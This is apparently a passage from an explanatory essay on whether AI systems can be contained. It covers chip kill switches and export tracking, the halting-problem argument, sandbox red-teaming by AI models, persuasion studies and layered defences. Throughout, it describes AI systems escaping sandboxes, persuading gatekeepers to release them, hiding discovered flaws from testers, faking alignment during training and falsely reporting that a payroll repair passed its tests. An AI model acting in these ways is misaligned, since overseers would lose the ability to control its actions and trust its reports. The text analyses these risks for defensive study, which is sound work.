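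A remote stop command is a serious security risk, because anyone who stole the key could shut down every chip at once. Expiring licences carry less of this risk, because a thief with the key used to issue them could run chips without permission but couldn't stop anyone else's. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block new licences until the old ones expired. Backups make the first harder and long licences make the second harder, though losing every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently.

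The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign buyers have reason to fear the legitimate key holder as well as hackers, since a government could refuse licences during a trade dispute. No design can remove that fear, because the switch exists to make refusal possible. Even an unproven suspicion can cause trouble for a chipmaker. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about a supposed back door in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that one existed. If buyers turn to chips without a switch, the switch controls a smaller share of the world's computing.

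### The Chip Security Act and the chips on sale

US lawmakers have moved towards tracking chips and away from disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, at first left room for remote kill switches, as Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a lighter version that required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

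In June, the bill's House sponsor offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported data-centre chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Regular inspections could qualify, as could checks that estimate a chip's location from signal delay. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need hardware changes. It doesn't prevent the department from considering stronger measures later, and it allows a waiver if the rules put US chipmakers at too great a disadvantage.

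The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Nvidia has already begun to track chips. On 30 November, it announced that companies outside the US that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The software only reads data from the servers and sends it to Nvidia, according to *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026), and Nvidia has set no date for the requirement.

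Processors have had built-in licences before. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that stay locked until the customer pays for them, but the lock doesn't stop the rest of the processor from working. No major AI accelerator is known to contain an off-switch like Petrie's.

The Act would help investigators find copies of a model abroad by showing where exported chips are. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, so if the payroll agent's model runs there, stopping it would still depend on the provider's own controls.

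## Whether a more capable system can be contained

Most of the failures described so far involved attackers about as skilled as the people who built the protection. Some researchers argue that no protection can hold a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Their arguments concern what a useful system must be allowed to do, what no program can decide, and how many flaws would be found by a system better at finding them.

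### A useful system has to affect something

The argument from usefulness has three premises:

1. A system is useful only if something outside it changes because of what it does.
2. Output that can change things for the better can also change them for the worse.
3. People can't reliably tell good output from bad when the system knows more than they do.

If all three are true, every useful system has a way to do harm, however strong its container is. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered running advanced AI in a simulated world that no information could leave. But people who only watch such a world still learn from it, and what they learn affects what they do. Chalmers therefore called perfect confinement "impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this conclusion in making a more pessimistic case.

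Engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) points out that a virtual machine must share resources with its host to be useful, because its owner wants to see the agent's screen and move files in and out. The package service that failed at OpenAI in July was there for the same reason.

One response is to restrict what the system can output. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, studied an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They thought developers should always confine an oracle physically, but that this would not make it safe, because its answers still reach people. Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, proposed restricting the answers too. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wrote that limiting a system to a small number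 of multiple-choice questions is effective but severely reduces its usefulness.

The answer to a four-option question carries 2 bits, so a system would have to answer 128 such questions to leak a 256-bit key. But limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm from a wrong answer. If the payroll company asks whether a patch is ready to install, a false "yes" takes only one bit and can lead the company to install a patch that underpays everyone.

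The best reply is that no useful system is perfectly safe, but a containment guarantee only rules out a named event, such as a change to the host's files. The argument gives no reason to think such a guarantee must fail. The third premise is also false for some tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a proof assistant can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. If the payroll company wants a payment schedule that meets 20 written rules, ordinary software can test all 20. It can't fully check an open-ended repair, because nobody has written down everything the repair should achieve.

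How much usefulness to give up is partly an economic question. Babcock and colleagues call containment "light" if it is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the system or its development, and "heavy" if it severely hinders either. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Training on an offline copy of the web is at least medium. Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), is about sandboxing software that researchers could use with programs at any level of intelligence.

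Containment can also hide what a system can do. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts want certain models to have controlled access to realistic online environments during tests. One of them is Dan Lahav, head of the testing company Irregular, whose configuration errors had let models onto the internet. His point is still fair, because a test in a sealed environment may underestimate a model's abilities, and a developer who trusts the result may then choose a container that is too weak.

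### The person who reads the output

Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that a clever system might persuade or trick its human operator into releasing it. Their evidence was a role-playing game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, although they would have gained money by refusing. Others repeated the result. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what worked.

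*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment with real money, AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

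The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Limiting how much of an AI's output an operator reads, and how fast it arrives, is therefore a plausible but partial containment measure. The slowed AI still matched experts who moved opinions by nearly 10 points. Participants' suspicion also offered little protection, because their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

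These experiments can't show how likely an operator would be to release an AI. Participants were strangers discussing public policy, with no instructions to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest. The effect faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this hardly matters for containment because a gatekeeper only has to approve the release once, even if they regret it the next day.

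Babcock and colleagues conclude that, past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations, and that at a higher level even its logs need careful handling. The payroll company can have a reviewer judge the patch and test results without reading the agent's explanation. It can also apply least privilege to the reviewer. If the agent persuades a reviewer who can approve patches but can't change the firewall, the reviewer may accept bad code but can't open the network.

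### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, argue that containment is impossible in principle. Their argument has three steps:

1. To contain a system is to stop it whenever it would harm people and to let it act otherwise.
2. This requires a procedure that decides, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people.
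3. No such procedure can exist.

The third step rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a second program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. This program would run forever if H predicted that it would finish, and finish if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong about it in both cases.

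Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. Take any program T and any input I, and put them in a program like this:

```
run T on I, with no outside connections
send everyone's salary to a stranger
```

The second line runs only if T finishes, so the whole program does harm exactly when T finishes on I. A detector that could always determine whether the whole program does harm could always determine whether T finishes on I. Since T can be any program, such a detector would contradict Turing's result.

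The proof is valid, but nothing in it depends on intelligence. It also applies to the payroll company's test scripts, and companies sandbox scripts every day. This works because a sandbox doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It lets the two-line program run and blocks the connection if the program tries to open it. If T runs forever, a time limit ends it. The second step of the argument is therefore false for any harm that requires an action the sandbox can block.

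The first step also requires more than containment normally does, because it forbids stopping a harmless program. A checker that may reject some harmless programs is possible. For example, it could accept only programs that come with a proof that they never open a connection. Even *On Controllability of AI* notes that the theorem covers only arbitrary programs, so results about particular programs are still possible.

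Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they think a superintelligence asked to deal with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This is a good objection to verifying the AI itself, but a weaker one to verifying the boundary, because the containment theorem for harnesses restricts only the harness and allows the AI any sequence of actions.

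Their own example of a hard case, "busy beavers", also shows that particular cases can be settled without a general method. Busy beavers are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016, nobody knew whether the best known program with five states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, could be beaten. In 2024, an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that it could not. There is still no method that works for every number of states.

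Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues, however, that the theorem does not, in general, settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained.

Computability theory also assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could run any program on it until the program either finishes or repeats a state, which would show that it will never finish. This is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

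The theorem still rules out an automatic filter that allows all harmless behaviour and blocks all harmful behaviour. This affects the payroll company because the agent's output is a program, and no test can correctly determine, for every possible patch, whether it will ever do harm. The company has to reject some good patches, accept some risk, or run the repaired software in a sandbox. A sandbox would not stop a patch from paying people the wrong amounts, because the software must be allowed to make payments.

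### Searching for flaws

The third argument concerns engineering more than mathematics:

1. A boundary complex enough to be useful contains flaws that its builders missed.
2. A more capable system finds more of these flaws.
3. One usable flaw is enough to get out.

Babcock and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code. An AI that did the same could set its score to the largest number the game can store, then look for flaws in the software running the game to get a larger one. It would break these boundaries only to raise its score, without having escape as a goal.

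Engineers can do most about the first premise. Suppose testers find each flaw with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. They have about an 8% chance of finding every flaw in a boundary with 50 flaws, but a 77% chance if it has only five. Making the boundary smaller can therefore help as much as making the testers much better. A proof can also rule out whole classes of flaw in the part it covers.

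The other reply is that defenders can use capable AI too, and can use it first. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that before OpenAI announced its offline training in October 2026, it had teams of its best hacking models attack isolated copies of its research systems. The models were given the systems' code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and passing information between environments meant to stay separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

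Besides the covert channels and weak internal services described earlier, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, configuration errors, and ways to escape virtual machines by combining several flaws. One flaw was a memory error in a widely used compression library. Its developers had corrected the mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released corrected versions on 21 October, and within a day of one major product's update, outside researchers had used the flaw to run their own code on the unpatched product. Attackers can learn from a published fix where to look, so a boundary is weakest between the release of a fix and its installation.

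Both sides can cite these results. Professional engineers had just rebuilt this system after a serious incident, and AI still found ways through it, which supports all three premises. But the defenders found these weaknesses before an uncontrolled model used them, and repaired them. Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power to continue the attacks and now includes them in the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed.

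A falling number of discoveries could mean that few flaws remain, or that the remaining ones are too hard for the current models to find. Ecologists estimate an animal population by making two catches and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method works for flaws. If one team finds 40 flaws, a second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, then the second team found 60% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 60% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain.

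This works only if the teams search independently. Two copies of the same model will tend to find and miss the same flaws. If 29 flaws had been on both lists, the estimated number remaining would be close to zero, even if there were many that neither copy could recognise. A company learns more from testers built on different models, or from a mixture of models and people.

Testing with "equally capable" AI has a further problem when the system to be contained is the most capable one in existence, because the only available testers are weaker models or the system itself. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that are unknown today. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may not be safe themselves. Developers can reduce the gap between tester and system by testing at intervals during training, so that each version faces a boundary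 that a slightly weaker version has recently attacked. This works less well if abilities rise sharply between tests.

Testing also depends on the testers' honesty. Engineers can reproduce a flaw that an AI reports, but they can't check a report that it found nothing in the same way. They could plant 20 flaws and see how many the AI reports, but an AI that wanted to hide a real flaw could report the planted ones and leave it out. OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models. That would make little difference to proofs, because a proof assistant checks them, but anyone relying on the models' tests of a boundary would have to assume the models were honest.

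### Layers that fail together

Babcock and colleagues propose defence in depth to guard against undiscovered flaws. They would arrange the layers so that an attacker must break the inner ones before reaching the outer ones, and put alarms in the outer layers, where the system has less chance to detect or disable them.

The arithmetic looks very favourable. If each of three layers fails once in 100 attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one attack in a million:

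0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that one attack in 1,000 involves something that defeats every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator's password. The total risk becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001.

That is about a thousand times the first figure, and adding layers barely changes it.

| Layers | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a shared cause of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
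| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With three layers, halving the probability of the shared cause of failure halves the risk, while adding a fourth layer reduces it by about 0.1%. A risk estimate of one in a million is therefore believable only if someone has shown that every shared cause is rarer than that, and few organisations have long enough records to do so.

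Layers are more likely to be independent if they run different code on different hardware, and if different people hold the authority to change them. Different code alone does not guarantee independence. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than independence would predict, partly because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. If one AI model writes the harness, the traffic filter and the monitoring software, the same oversight could cause all three to fail.

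People can also be a shared cause of failure. If a single administrator can change the sandbox, the firewall and the monitoring, a system that persuades or deceives that administrator defeats every layer without finding a software flaw. The payroll company could give control of the firewall and the virtual machines to different people, and let neither switch off the alarms.

Independence also depends on repairing flaws quickly. Suppose a flaw appears in each of two layers about once a year. If engineers find and fix each flaw within a day, each layer is open about one day in 365, and both are open together about one day in 133,000. If flaws go unnoticed for six months, each layer is open about half the time, and both are open together about a quarter of the time. A strong outer layer can let flaws go unnoticed for longer by hiding failures inside it, as the Therac-20's hardware hid errors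 in its software. With an alarm on the inner layer, the company learns of the first failure while the outer layer is still holding.

### Containment and alignment

Alignment means making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this "motivation selection" and distinguished it from "capability control", which limits what a system can do. Alfonseca and colleagues list Bostrom's four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting (using inferior hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the system down. Bostrom regarded these as temporary or supplementary measures. People build a powerful system to use it, so they will eventually give it wider access, and its confinement until then is little evidence of what it will do outside the box.

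Others argue that safety should not rest on the system's values, because nobody can yet verify them. *Guillotine* (2025), which proposes a hypervisor for isolating hostile AI, argues that a model can pretend to be aligned during training and behave differently afterwards. It adds that if alignment makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, some input can still trigger it. *Guillotine* concludes that developers must use sandboxing as well as alignment.

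Both views fit into one formula:

P(escape) = P(the system tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries).

Alignment reduces how often a model tries to escape, and containment reduces how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose a model tries to cross its boundary in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, so that it escapes on average once in 10 million tasks. If a more capable model tries just as often but succeeds every time, the rate rises to once in 10,000 tasks, and only better alignment can reduce it.

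Bostrom's side expects the probability that an escape attempt succeeds to approach 1 as systems become more capable. The other side replies that developers can't measure the probability of an attempt well, because a system that hides its aims will look as if it never tries. The arguments about search and layers suggest that success becomes more likely with capability, but they don't show that its probability must reach 1 for a boundary that is small, largely proved and continually attacked by strong models. For today's large and frequently changed research systems, OpenAI's tests suggest that Bostrom's expectation is closer to the truth.

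OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model gains wider access, and requires a safety review before each new stage. This is reasonable, but it makes the review critical. The company uses the model's good behaviour when it had little opportunity to do harm to predict what it will do when it has much more opportunity.

The sandbox is supposed to let messages through to the manager, so the second factor is already close to 1 for harms such as the payroll agent's false report that a repair had passed its tests.
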